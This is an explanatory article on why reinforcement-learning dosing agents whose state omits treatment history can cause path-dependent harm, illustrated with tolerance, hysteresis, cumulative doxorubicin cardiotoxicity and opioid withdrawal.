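# When the harm of an action depends on history an agent's state omits

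## What does it mean for an agent's state to omit history?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to make a sequence of decisions. Researchers have trained agents to play video games, control robots, and choose doses of insulin, heparin and morphine. In most of this work the agent bases its actions on a description of the present, such as a patient's latest blood glucose reading or pain score. That is often enough, but not when the harm an action does depends on what came before it, as is common in medicine. An opioid dose that relieves one person's pain can stop another person's breathing, and the only difference between them may be what each took over the previous month. If the agent's description of the present doesn't reflect that month, the agent has to treat the two people alike.

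An agent acts in discrete time steps. At each step, as the introductory text *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the agent receives a state, picks an action, and gets back the next state and a single number, the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from a state. For example, in *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing*, Basu, Legault and colleagues (2023) trained agents on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The actions were insulin doses of 0 to 5 units. The reward was +10 for each step on which blood glucose was between 100 and 150, and −100 if it fell below 70 or rose above 200, which also ended the run. A further penalty, a tenth of the square of the dose, discouraged overdosing.

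Training aims at the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kevin Murphy's survey of the field, gives an example of discounting with γ = 0.99, in which a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives in 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives in 17. With the same γ, organ damage worth −100 that appears 300 steps after a dose counts for only about −5 at the time of the dose. Discounting can therefore make an agent give little weight to a late harm even when it can predict that harm. Missing history is a separate problem, because the agent lacks information it needs to predict the harm, and setting γ to 1 does not supply that information.

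### States, observations and histories

The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it with four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$ that gives the expected immediate reward. (Many authors list the discount factor as a fifth.) The model is named for the Markov property, the assumption that, given the current state and action, also knowing the earlier states would not change the prediction of the next state or the reward.

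In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) state the assumption in terms closer to medicine, saying that a finite set of state variables is enough to summarise the history of treatments and covariates (measured characteristics of the patient). That seems like a lot to assume about a patient, and whether it holds depends on which variables the designer chose.

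Simple treatments use one letter, $s$, for three things that need separate names here. The environment state is everything about the world now that affects what happens next, whether or not anyone observes it. In a patient, it includes the sensitivity of the drug's receptors and the condition of the liver, as well as the amount of drug in the blood. The observation is what the system measures at one step. The agent state is the summary of past and present that the policy, and usually the reward, takes as input. Murphy's survey writes the agent state as $z$ and updates it with the rule $z_{t+1} = SU(z_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$, which combines the old summary with the latest action and observation. In an MDP the three coincide, but in general they do not. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the environment state can satisfy the Markov property while the sequence of observations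 does not, so the agent may do better with a state of its own, computed from the history, which is the full sequence of observations and actions so far.

The model for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It adds to the MDP a set of possible observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation, given the last action and the state it led to. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that finds its way around an office building where many corridor junctions look alike. A robot that maps its latest observation directly to an action has to do the same thing at every junction that looks the same. To tell the junctions apart, it needs some memory of how it got there.

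### Two patients who look the same

The following example has the same structure but higher stakes. Two patients arrive in pain, and a blood test finds no drug in either. One took a high dose of an opioid every day for a month and has become tolerant, so a given level of the drug now has a weaker effect. The other took none. A pharmacy file records both histories, but the agent's state contains only the pain score and the blood level. The agent can give a high dose or a low one. The payoffs below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and have no clinical basis.

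| | High dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerant patient | +10 | −5 |
| Patient with no earlier exposure | −100 | +4 |
| Average over equal numbers of each | −45 | −0.5 |

The high dose relieves the tolerant patient but endangers the unexposed one, who gets relief from the low dose. The low dose would leave the tolerant patient in pain. An agent that cannot tell the two patients apart does best by giving everyone the low dose, for an average of −0.5. An agent that reads the pharmacy file gives each patient the right dose and averages (10 + 4)/2 = +7. Omitting this variable therefore lowers the average by 7.5 points per patient. More training does not narrow the gap, because training only searches among policies that the agent state can express.

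Choosing doses at random does not help either. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that an agent that cannot distinguish two places sometimes gains by acting at random, because it then has some chance of doing the right thing in each. With these payoffs, however, any random mixture of high and low doses averages between −45 and −0.5, so always giving the low dose is still the best available policy.

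An average also doesn't show which patients are harmed. Suppose nine patients in ten are tolerant, as might be true at a chronic pain clinic. High doses now average 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, and low doses average −4.1. The best policy for the agent without the file is now to give everyone the high dose, and the one patient in ten with no earlier exposure receives the full −100. The training has worked correctly, since this is the best policy the agent's state allows.

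This is path-dependent harm, which means that the harm of an action differs between two histories ending in the same agent state. Drug regulation deals with a similar case. The US prescribing information for the fentanyl skin patch, *Fentanyl Transdermal*, reserves the patch for opioid-tolerant patients and defines tolerance by a record of doses, for instance at least 60 mg of oral morphine a day for a week or longer. This case is less clear-cut than the invented one, because someone who meets that criterion is still taking an opioid, which a blood test would usually find. But the test would not show whether they had been taking it for a week or only since that morning.

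### Where the Markov assumption fails

Past doses can break the assumption in two places, the dynamics and the reward.

Basu and colleagues describe the simplest case in which omitted history affects the dynamics. A drug goes on acting for many time steps after the patient takes it, so the next state depends on a run of recent doses, but the transition function of an MDP accounts only for the latest one. In their formulation the reward can stay Markov, because a glucose reading of 60 is equally bad however the patient reached it. But the agent can't foresee that the insulin already in the body will take the reading down to 60. They report that most earlier work on reinforcement learning for glucose control treated the current reading as a sufficient description of the patient.

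The FDA, the US drug regulator, warns of a condition in which opioids increase pain instead of relieving it, more often at higher doses and with longer use. Prescribers find it hard to recognise and may respond by raising the dose, which can worsen the symptoms and add to the risk of respiratory depression (dangerously slow or shallow breathing). Suppose an agent reads only the pain score. After a few days of treatment, a higher score may call for more of the drug. After months of treatment, the same score may be caused by the drug, and raising the dose would then make the pain worse. The agent sees the same score and takes the same action in both cases, but the next score differs.

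Past doses can affect the reward by changing how bad an outcome is. Suppose a designer wants to penalise any dose that takes a patient past a lifetime limit. The readings just before and after that dose may be the same as on every earlier occasion. In that case, a Markov reward, which is computed only from the current state, action and next state, will not differ for the dose that breaches the limit unless the state includes the total so far. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) models such problems as an otherwise ordinary MDP whose reward function takes the whole sequence of states so far as input. Regular decision processes, which *Regular Decision Processes for Grid Worlds* (2021) applies to simple navigation tasks, let both rewards and transitions depend on the past.

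The same pharmacology can make either the reward or the dynamics depend on history, depending on how the designer writes the reward. In the two-patient table, the −100 attaches directly to the dose, so the reward depends on history. If the designer instead scored the patient's breathing one step later, the reward would be Markov and only the dynamics would depend on history. The distinction matters for repairs because scoring breathing correctly does not help the agent foresee that the breathing will stop, and an agent that does foresee it will still do harm if the reward doesn't penalize the harm.

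Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give a pair of conditions that line up with these two places. Write $H_t$ for the history, $Z_t$ for the agent state and $A_t$ for the action. The conditions are

$$\mathbb{E}[R_t \mid H_t, A_t] = r(Z_t, A_t) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{P}(Z_{t+1} \mid H_t, A_t) = P(Z_{t+1} \mid Z_t, A_t).$$

The two conditions mean that, once the agent state is known, the rest of the history doesn't help predict the reward or the next agent state. When both hold, the best policy that uses only the agent state does as well as the best policy that uses the full history. In the example of the two patients, the agent state fails the reward condition because a high dose has an expected reward of +10 after one history and −100 after the other. If the agent state also included breathing rate, it would fail the condition on predicting the next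 agent state too.

Meeting both conditions shows only that the agent state is good enough for the reward as the designer wrote it. If that reward has no term for slowed breathing, and the agent state omits breathing, the state can fully satisfy both conditions while patients come to harm.

### Putting the past back into the state

In principle, a designer can always remove the dependence on history by enlarging the state. Murphy's survey notes in a footnote that the Markov assumption loses no generality, because a suitably expanded state can hold the entire past. With the full history as the agent state, both of Sinha and Mahajan's conditions hold trivially. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point for processes in which every observation and reward may depend on the entire preceding history. An agent that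 stores the full history can imitate any policy.

With two possible doses and ten possible readings per step, the number of distinct histories grows twentyfold at each step and reaches about 10³⁹ after 30 steps. An agent that treated each history as a separate state would almost never meet the same one twice, so what it learned in one would not help it in the next. In practice, designers use state augmentation, which means adding a variable, such as a running total, in the hope that the enlarged state has the Markov property.

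Basu and colleagues add a decaying running total of past doses. If $a_t$ is the dose at step $t$, the new variable $e_t$ starts at zero and follows

$$e_t = \lambda e_{t-1} + a_{t-1},$$

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of a dose's effect that survives from one step to the next. A single number thus stands in for the entire list of doses, on the assumptions that each dose decays at a constant rate and that the effects simply add up. With λ = 0 the variable holds only the most recent dose. With λ = 1 nothing decays and it becomes the cumulative dose, the total amount of the drug received so far.

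This is a sensible repair for insulin still at work in the body, but it would not help with the two patients. Their blood is clear of the drug, so a variable that tracks residual drug is about zero for both, and the agent is back to −0.5. The state would need a variable with a much longer memory, perhaps the average daily dose over the past month. A window of recent observations and actions, another common choice, has the same weakness, since seven days of records would not show the doses of a patient who stopped eight days ago. An augmented state can be Markov with respect to one effect of a drug but not another. Whether a particular design is Markov therefore depends on whether the information its state omits would change the expected reward or what happens next.

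All of this assumes that someone kept a record. If the pharmacy file does not exist, or the patient bought the drug elsewhere, there is nothing to copy into the agent's state. The agent can then at best hold a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden environment states given the history it has.

### Four kinds of path-dependent harm

Pharmacology supplies four kinds of path-dependent harm, and they call for different additions to the state.

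Accumulation is the simplest case. Each dose adds a little damage that heals slowly or not at all, and the harm of the next dose depends on the total damage so far. The cumulative dose is the natural variable to add to the state.

Tolerance means that earlier exposure to a drug weakens the response to a given level of it. The two-patient example involves tolerance, and the agent there could give too little to the tolerant patient or far too much to someone it wrongly treats as tolerant.

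Withdrawal refers to the harmful effects that appear when a patient reduces or stops a drug to which the body has adapted. To avoid them, the Texas Vendor Drug Program's guidance on fentanyl tablets that dissolve in the cheek recommends lowering the dose gradually. Giving no drug may therefore be the dangerous action, but reward functions tend not to penalise it. A penalty that grows with the square of the dose, like the one in the insulin task, is zero when the dose is zero. If used for opioids with no opposing term, such a penalty would favour stopping abruptly.

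The last kind of harm depends on the order or spacing of doses, even when the total is the same. Suppose a patient receives 4 units over three steps and the decaying total has λ = 0.5. If all 4 units come at the first step, the decaying total is 1 after the third. If all 4 come at the third step, it is 4, and one more dose is much riskier. The cumulative dose is 4 in both cases, so an agent state that tracks accumulation can still omit spacing. Even an exact measurement of the drug in the blood may not be enough to determine its effect, because the same drug level can have two different effects depending on how the patient reached it, which pharmacologists call hysteresis.

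## Why can the same drug level do different harm at different times?

Doctors often estimate how much of a drug is at work in a patient by measuring its plasma concentration, the amount of drug per litre of the fluid part of the blood. Most drugs act somewhere else, at an effect site such as the brain or the heart muscle, where the level is hard to measure. A plasma reading is a good substitute as long as the two levels rise and fall together. The most common models of drug action assume that they do, according to *Understanding the Hysteresis Loop Conundrum in Pharmacokinetic / Pharmacodynamic Relationships* (Louizos, Yáñez and colleagues, 2014).

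Those models usually turn concentration into effect with the Emax curve, also known as the Hill equation:

$$E = \frac{E_{max}\, C^n}{EC_{50}^n + C^n}$$

Here $E$ is the effect, $C$ the concentration, $E_{max}$ the largest effect the drug can produce, $EC_{50}$ the concentration that produces half of it, and $n$ the steepness of the curve. With $n = 1$ and an $EC_{50}$ of 5 mg/L, a level of 5 gives 50% of the maximum effect, 10 gives 67% and 20 gives 80%, so the second doubling adds less than the first. Time does not appear in the equation. If plasma concentration could always be used as $C$, an agent could work out the drug's present effect from a blood test and ignore the earlier doses.

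Researchers can check the assumption by taking a series of blood samples after a dose, plotting the drug's effect against its plasma level, and joining the points in the order of sampling. If the assumption holds, the line climbs the Emax curve while the body absorbs the drug and comes back down the same curve while the body clears it. For many drugs, the line returns by a different path, forming a loop, which is the sign of hysteresis. The effect at a given level is larger later on if the loop runs counter-clockwise and smaller if it runs clockwise.

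### What turns the loop one way or the other

The simplest cause of a counter-clockwise loop is delay. Holford, in *Pharmacodynamic principles and the time course of delayed and cumulative drug effects*, traces delays to three steps. The drug has to reach its receptors, bind to them, and then change something in the body that takes time to change. Thiopental, an anaesthetic, reaches the brain so fast that the gap between its levels in blood and brain halves in about a minute. Digoxin also reaches the heart quickly, but it takes a long time to reach equilibrium with its receptors because it comes off them slowly. Warfarin slows the production of clotting factors, but those already in the blood have an average half-life of about 14 hours, so a new dose typically takes two to three days to show its full effect on clotting.

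Louizos and colleagues list further causes. The body may convert the drug into an active metabolite, a breakdown product with the same kind of effect, which builds up as the original drug disappears. The drug may also sensitise the tissue, for example by increasing the number of receptors, so that the same level has a greater effect.

Clockwise loops arise when something counteracts the drug over time. With tolerance, receptors become fewer or less responsive, which raises the $EC_{50}$ or lowers the $E_{max}$. With feedback, the body opposes the change, as when the heart speeds up after a drug lowers blood pressure. Some metabolites also block the receptor that the original drug activates.

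A loop can also come from the measurement alone. Blood from an arm vein can lag behind the arterial blood that feeds the brain, which produces a clockwise loop even if the brain has not adapted. An assay that cannot distinguish a drug from its metabolites, or that counts protein-bound drug along with free drug, can produce a loop in either direction. In those cases a better measurement would remove the loop, and the agent would need no memory. A loop therefore shows that the plasma reading omits something relevant, but not necessarily history.

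### Two loops measured in people

Vyas, Prakash and Singh (2010), in *QTc interval prolongation by fexofenadine in healthy human volunteers*, reported a counter-clockwise loop for fexofenadine, a common hay-fever drug. They gave six volunteers a single dose and, over the next ten hours, took blood samples and recorded the heart's electrical activity at the same times. They measured the QTc interval, the time the heart's main chambers take to activate and reset electrically, corrected for heart rate. A long interval raises the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm. Two hours after the dose, the mean plasma level was 361 ng/mL and the mean QTc was 422 milliseconds. At six hours the level was almost the same, at 350 ng/mL, but the mean QTc was 469.5 milliseconds. The mean QTc was lowest at three hours, when the plasma level peaked.

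This is weak evidence about fexofenadine. The study had no placebo group, so the interval might have lengthened during the day anyway. The paper gives the dose as 60 mg in one place and 180 mg in another. One volunteer's reading of 537 milliseconds at six hours accounts for part of the gap, although the means still differ by about 37 milliseconds without that person. Vyas and colleagues also cite two longer placebo-controlled studies, lasting six and twelve months, that found no significant effect on QTc. The data are more useful for showing how such a loop would mislead someone who checked the heart only when the blood level peaked, since they would have found nothing wrong.

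The evidence for a clockwise loop is better. Hysek, Simmler and colleagues (2012), in *Duloxetine Inhibits Effects of MDMA ("Ecstasy") In Vitro and in Humans*, gave 125 mg of MDMA to 16 healthy volunteers who had never taken it before. The study was double-blind, and each volunteer also had placebo sessions, with at least ten days between sessions. Plasma levels peaked at an average of 221 ng/mL after a little over two hours, then fell with a half-life of about eight hours. Volunteers' ratings of the drug's effect peaked at 87 on a 100-point scale, but ratings and blood pressure returned to baseline within six hours.

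The half-life implies that about 160 ng/mL was still in the blood at that point. While the level was rising, less than 100 ng/mL had been enough to produce half the maximum effect. Hysek and colleagues attribute the difference to acute tolerance. That is plausible, but the loop alone cannot establish it, because MDMA works largely by releasing stored serotonin and noradrenaline, and a shrinking store would produce the same loop.

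In the same experiment, taking a different drug beforehand also changed the effect of a given plasma level. In one condition, the volunteers took the antidepressant duloxetine 16 hours and 4 hours before the MDMA. Duloxetine blocks the transporters through which MDMA acts, so it cut the peak rating from 87 to 33 even though it raised the peak MDMA level by 16%. An agent that read only the MDMA level would have predicted a slightly stronger effect.

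When a drug's effect is delayed, a dosing agent sees little effect at first and may give another dose before the first has reached its target. When the effect fades early, the agent may give more of the drug to restore it while most of the last dose is still in the blood. This is especially dangerous if the harmful effects do not fade as quickly as the wanted ones.

### One added variable can close the loop

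For a delay, pharmacologists have a standard repair. They add an imaginary effect compartment, whose drug level $C_e$ follows the plasma level $C_p$ at a limited speed:

$$\frac{dC_e}{dt} = k_{e0}\,(C_p - C_e)$$

The larger the gap between the two levels, the faster $C_e$ closes it. The constant $k_{e0}$ sets the speed, and half of any gap closes in a time of $\ln 2 / k_{e0}$. Nobody measures $C_e$ directly. As Holford explains, modellers deduce its time course from that of the observed effect, in practice by finding the value of $k_{e0}$ that best closes the loop.

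Suppose that $k_{e0}$ is 0.5 per hour and an infusion holds the plasma level at 10 mg/L for the first three hours. During the infusion, the equation's solution is $C_e = 10\,(1 - e^{-0.5t})$, which gives 3.9 mg/L after one hour and 7.8 after three. For simplicity, suppose also that the drug vanishes from the plasma as soon as the infusion stops. The effects below come from applying the Emax curve, with $n = 1$ and an $EC_{50}$ of 5 mg/L, to the effect-site level.

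| Time | Plasma level (mg/L) | Effect-site level (mg/L) | Effect (% of maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 | 3.9 | 44 |
| 3 hours | 10 | 7.8 | 61 |
| 4.4 hours | 0 | 3.9 | 44 |

When effect is plotted against plasma level, these points don't fit a single curve. A level of 10 goes with effects of both 44% and 61%, and an effect of 44% goes with levels of both 10 and 0. When effect is plotted against effect-site level, the first and last rows fall on the same point and all the points lie on one Emax curve, so the loop disappears.

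An agent can keep this variable up to date with very little memory. If it updates once an hour and the plasma level is steady in between, the equation becomes

$$C_{e,t} = \lambda\, C_{e,t-1} + (1-\lambda)\, C_{p,t-1}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-k_{e0}} \approx 0.61.$$

This has the same form as the decaying total that Basu and colleagues added for insulin, with plasma levels in place of doses. The agent still needs the plasma level. The effect is the same at one hour and at 4.4 hours, but it is about to rise at one hour and about to fall at 4.4, and only the plasma level distinguishes the two times. Given the infusion rate, the effect and the plasma level together have the Markov property in this model, but neither has it alone.

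### Where one variable is too few

Modelling a real delay can require more than one extra variable. De Witte, Rottschäfer and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling the delay between pharmacokinetics and EEG effects of morphine in rats*, reanalysed an experiment in which rats received ten-minute infusions of morphine at doses of up to 40 mg/kg. They used brain-wave recordings from 54 rats to compare several models of the lag between plasma level and brain activity. Among the models driven by plasma level alone, a single compartment for slow binding to the receptor fitted much worse than a chain of two compartments, in which the drug passes through a transit stage before it reaches the effect site. Each stage had a half-time of about 18 minutes. An agent that tracked only one lagging level would get the timing wrong, especially just after a dose, when a chain of delays responds more slowly than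 a single one.

The lag itself may change. Simon and von Fabeck (2025), in *Are plasma drug concentrations still necessary?*, give the example of levodopa, a treatment for Parkinson's disease. Its benefit trails its plasma level by a lag that may vary as the disease progresses or with repeated doses, so they recommend treating the lag as time-varying. A fixed $k_{e0}$ learned from patients early in the disease could then be wrong for the same patients years later. SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants, fit the simple model even less well. Their plasma levels settle within days, but the benefit takes several weeks because it depends on slow changes in the brain, not on the drug's arrival there.

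The effect compartment also doesn't help with most clockwise loops. It delays the predicted effect, but the effect of MDMA faded too early, so adding the compartment would make the fit worse. Tolerance needs a separate variable that tracks how far the body has adapted. If a drug has both a delay and tolerance, the two can partly cancel in the plot, so a narrow loop doesn't prove that the plasma level is enough to predict the effect.

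Simon and von Fabeck take a more general test from causal inference. If a change in dosing would alter the effect even with the concentration held fixed, then the dose does not act only through the concentration. This is close to Sinha and Mahajan's test of an agent state. In one of Simon and von Fabeck's examples, a controlled study of alcohol, people felt more intense effects when their blood alcohol rose quickly, as with spirits, than when it rose slowly, as with beer, although total exposure was similar. But quick drinking also produces a higher peak, so the comparison doesn't show that the speed itself matters.

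### Harm that adds up: doxorubicin and the heart

In all these examples the missing variable eventually returns to normal, but much of the damage from doxorubicin, a widely used chemotherapy drug, stays. Patients usually receive a dose every three weeks. Little of the previous dose remains in the blood by then, but each dose can leave some injury to the heart muscle. Oncologists therefore track the cumulative dose, in milligrams per square metre of body surface (mg/m²).

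The most cited estimates of the risk come from *Congestive Heart Failure in Patients Treated with Doxorubicin* (Swain, Whaley and Ewer, 2003), which analysed 630 patients with advanced breast cancer or small cell lung cancer. These patients had received placebo assignments in three randomised trials of dexrazoxane, a heart-protecting drug. Each cycle added 50 mg/m² of doxorubicin to a patient's total dose. Doxorubicin caused heart failure in 32 patients, or 5.1%. Most patients stopped at fairly low total doses, so this figure is a poor guide to the risk at high ones.

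Swain and colleagues estimated that risk with the Kaplan–Meier method, which normally tracks the fraction of a group still free of some event over time. They used cumulative dose in place of time. Patients who stopped treatment without heart failure left the calculation at their final dose. An estimated 84.3% of patients would remain free of heart failure up to 500 mg/m². Five of the 41 patients still in the calculation at 550 mg/m² developed heart failure, so the fraction still free falls to 84.3% × 36/41 = 74%, and the estimated risk by that dose is 26%.

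The same numbers give the risk of each further dose. Heart failure occurred in 4 of 131 patients (3%) at a total dose of 400 mg/m², in 6 of 71 (8%) at 500, and in 5 of 41 (12%) at 550. Giving another 50 mg/m² therefore does more harm the more of the drug a patient has already received. This makes doxorubicin a measured case of path-dependent harm for any agent whose state omits the total dose.

In the trials, regular heart scans were a poor guide to who would develop heart failure, which suggests that a designer could not safely replace the dose record with a direct measurement of the heart. The scans measured the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. Of the 32 patients with heart failure, 21 had a fall of less than 30 percentage points, and many patients with similar falls never developed it. On a broader definition of a cardiac event,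 which also counted smaller falls, 29 of the 32 had one during the trial, but so did 120 patients who did not go on to drug-related heart failure. The harm was also often late, with only 11 of the 32 developing heart failure during the trial and the rest afterwards. In people treated as children, the chronic form usually appears in their 20s, 30s or 40s, according to *Neprilysin Inhibition in the Prevention of Anthracycline-Induced Cardiotoxicity* (Sobiborowicz-Sadowska, Kamińska and Cudnoch-Jędrzejewska, 2023).

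### Why the estimates differ

The earlier standard was a 1979 study by Von Hoff and colleagues, which found much lower risks.

| Cumulative dose (mg/m²) | Von Hoff and colleagues | Swain and colleagues (standard error) | Patients still in Swain's calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3% | 5% (1.6) | 131 |
| 500 | – | 16% (3.7) | 71 |
| 550 | 7% | 26% (5.4) | 41 |
| 700 | 18% | 48% (9.4) | 7 |

At 400 mg/m² the two studies agree within the margin of error. At 550 mg/m² they differ by more than three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. The main reason is probably that the later trials checked for heart failure more thoroughly. Von Hoff and colleagues worked from past records and counted heart failure only where the treating doctor had noticed symptoms and blamed the drug. They suspected their figures were too low, partly for this reason and partly because many of their patients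 had received small doses. The later trials examined patients at set doses and followed them after they left, and a cardiologist who did not know their treatment reviewed the possible cases.

Some features of the later study could have pushed its figures up. Its patients were seriously ill, and all also received cyclophosphamide, which can strain the heart, though Swain and colleagues think the effect was small at these doses. The cardiologist also sensibly considered the cumulative dose when deciding whether doxorubicin was to blame. This made a patient with a high total more likely to count as a case than a patient with the same symptoms and a low total, which would steepen the curve. The National Cancer Institute's *Heart Risks of Doxorubicin Higher Than Previously Reported* notes that the company funding the work made both doxorubicin and dexrazoxane, and so stood to gain from evidence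 that patients need protection.

The 48% figure is the least reliable. The estimate jumps from 32% to 48% at a total dose of 650 mg/m² because three of 13 patients developed heart failure, and it stays at 48% at 700 mg/m² only because none of the seven remaining patients did. The evidence seems to support a steep rise in risk above 400 mg/m², but not a precise estimate at 700.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *Doxorubicin-induced heart failure in cancer patients*, used national insurance records for 58,541 Korean patients and found heart failure in 4%. After adjusting for age, other illnesses and other treatments, they found no significant link between heart failure and the number of doxorubicin cycles. Breast cancer patients who had eight or more cycles had 1.23 times the hazard of those who had one to four (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.52). This is weak evidence against a dose effect,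 because cycles are a crude measure of dose and the count looks unreliable. The paper gives a mean of eight cycles even though 91% of patients had seven or fewer. Other parts of the patients' histories were more strongly linked to heart failure. Breast cancer patients who received the antibody trastuzumab after doxorubicin had nearly three times the hazard of those who did not, and high blood pressure multiplied the hazard by about 2.5.

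*Cardiotoxicity, survival, and dexrazoxane use in patients with soft tissue sarcoma* (Vitfell-Rasmussen, Aggerholm-Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) studied 106 Danish patients and found heart damage in 6% of those who received less than 450 mg/m² and 7% of those who received more. These similar rates probably don't show that dose is harmless, because almost everyone in the high-dose group received dexrazoxane, compared with 71% in the low-dose group, and the two percentages rest on seven cases in total. A model trained on such records without a variable for dexrazoxane could easily learn that high total doses are safe.

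### What the dose limits assume

Current limits on the total dose vary by source. The Danish team gives the usual maximum as 450 mg/m², or six cycles of 75, and notes that one large trial allowed 600 with dexrazoxane. *Lifestyle and Pharmacological Interventions to Prevent Anthracycline-Related Cardiotoxicity in Cancer Patients*, a 2025 review, puts the guideline limit for most patients at 400 to 450. The PDR drug reference *Adriamycin PFS* gives a lifetime maximum of 550 but recommends more frequent heart checks above 300. *Precision Treatment of Anthracycline-Induced Cardiotoxicity* reports that the 2022 European cardiology guidelines class a total of 250 or more as high risk.

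The US prescribing information, Pfizer's *doxorubicin hydrochloride*, lists a risk that rises gradually with the total dose: 1 to 2% at 300 mg/m², 3 to 5% at 400, 5 to 8% at 450 and 6 to 20% at 500. Swain's 16% at 500 falls inside the last range. *Role of mitochondria in doxorubicin-mediated cardiotoxicity* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2024) summarises an older series by Lefrak and colleagues that suggested a sharper jump, with heart failure in 0.27% of patients at or below 550 and 30% above it. Swain's curve has no such jump, and about a quarter of patients would have heart failure by 550. Setting a limit therefore means judging how much risk the cancer treatment justifies, and an agent that knew only whether a patient was under the limit would miss most of the information in the total dose.

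The total also has to cover more than one drug. On its label, Pfizer instructs doctors to include earlier doses of related drugs, which must be converted because equal doses are not equivalent. In the European conversion table, 100 mg/m² of doxorubicin equals 125 mg/m² of epirubicin or 167 mg/m² of daunorubicin. A patient who received 250 mg/m² of epirubicin years ago therefore starts with the equivalent of 200 mg/m² of doxorubicin. An agent that counts only doses from the current course would start in the wrong state.

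### When the total is the same and the result is not

Even a complete and correctly weighted total may not be enough to predict a drug's effect. Holford's example is furosemide, which relieves the swelling and breathlessness of heart failure by making the kidneys excrete sodium and, with it, water. He compares one dose of 120 mg with three doses of 40 mg given four hours apart. The total dose and the total exposure (the area under the curve of plasma level over time) are the same, but the three small doses remove about 50% more sodium over 12 hours.

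The Emax curve explains why. The peak level after 40 mg already produces nearly 80% of the maximum effect. The peak after 120 mg is three times as high, but with a steepness of $n = 3$ that raises the effect only to about 99%. Most of the extra drug in the large dose arrives when the kidneys can hardly respond to it, whereas each of three smaller doses passes through the part of the curve where more drug still increases the effect. Pharmacologists call this schedule dependence. With furosemide, the extra response may be welcome or harmful, since at its maximum effect the drug removes more sodium per hour than a litre of plasma contains, which can greatly affect blood pressure.

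Holford says that the cumulative effect of drugs that bind irreversibly, such as the cancer drugs cisplatin, cyclophosphamide and busulfan, depends only on the total dose, not on its rate or frequency. Each molecule that binds has a lasting effect, whichever dose it came from. For these drugs, the right variable to add to the agent's state is the total dose given so far.

A running total of drug exposure is sufficient to track harm only if the harm per period is proportional to the drug level $C$. Compare one period at a level of 3 with three periods of the same length at a level of 1. If harm is proportional to the level, both schedules do 3 units of harm. If harm levels off, as in $C/(1+C)$, the single period does 0.75 units and the three periods do 1.5 in total, which is the furosemide pattern. If harm grows with the square of the level, the single period does 9 units and the three periods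 do 3 in total. In the last two cases, the agent should keep a running total of the harm itself, using the right curve to convert the drug level at each step into harm before adding it.

Doxorubicin seems to belong partly with the drugs for which high peaks are worse. Von Hoff and colleagues found less heart failure with weekly doses than with larger doses every three weeks. The meta-analysis *Cardiotoxicity of anthracycline agents for the treatment of cancer* pooled four randomised trials that compared rapid injection of doxorubicin or its relative epirubicin with slow infusion. The odds of clinical heart damage were about four times as high with rapid injection (odds ratio 4.13, 95% confidence interval 1.75 to 9.72). One explanation, given in the review *Anthracycline-induced cardiotoxicity*, is that heart damage follows the peak plasma level while the effect on the tumour mainly follows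 the total dose. However, the same review reports that infusions of more than 48 hours gave children with leukaemia no more protection than rapid injection.

If that explanation is right, an agent that records only the cumulative dose would have no reason to choose the infusion, even when the infusion would spare the heart without making the treatment much less effective.

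## How do tolerance and withdrawal make both dosing and stopping dangerous?

Unlike the total dose of doxorubicin a patient has received, which can only go up, tolerance builds with use and fades during a break, so a running total cannot describe it. The adaptation behind tolerance can also outlast the drug, which leads to withdrawal. A single hidden variable that changes slowly is enough to produce both tolerance and withdrawal.

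### One variable, two dangers

Let $C$ be the drug level and $M$ the body's adaptation to it, measured on the same scale. Adaptation follows the drug at a limited speed $k$, and the net effect is what remains after adaptation has pushed back:

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = k\,(C - M), \qquad \text{net effect} = 2C - M$$

The first equation has the same form as the effect-compartment equation, except that the lagging quantity opposes the drug. The numbers below are invented. An effect of zero is the person's normal state, a positive effect might be pain relief with slower breathing, and a negative effect might be pain and agitation.

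Someone who has never taken the drug has $M = 0$, so a first dose that brings the level $C$ to 10 has an effect of 20. If the level stays at 10, $M$ climbs towards 10 and the effect falls towards 10, which is tolerance. If the drug then suddenly disappears, $C$ is 0 but $M$ is still 10, so the effect is −10, which is withdrawal. After a long break, $M$ is back to 0 and the old dose has an effect of 20 again.

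People often raise the dose as the effect fades, which makes it more dangerous to return to the drug later. To keep the effect at 20 in the long run, the level has to reach 20, because $M$ will also rise to 20. After a long break, that level would have an effect of 40, twice what the person ever felt during steady use.

The next table follows someone who stops at a level of 10, supposing that $M$ halves every week.

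| Time since stopping | Adaptation $M$ | Effect of taking nothing | Effect of returning to a level of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| 1 week | 5 | −5 | 15 |
| 2 weeks | 2.5 | −2.5 | 17.5 |
| 4 weeks | 0.6 | −0.6 | 19.4 |

In this model, the effect of the old dose grows by exactly as much as withdrawal eases, so people feel well again at about the time their old dose has become most dangerous.

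Giving no drug today is therefore harmless to someone with $M = 0$ but has an effect of −10 on someone with $M = 10$, even though a blood test reads zero for both. To penalise an abrupt stop, a reward would have to depend on recent doses, perhaps through an automaton that tracks them.

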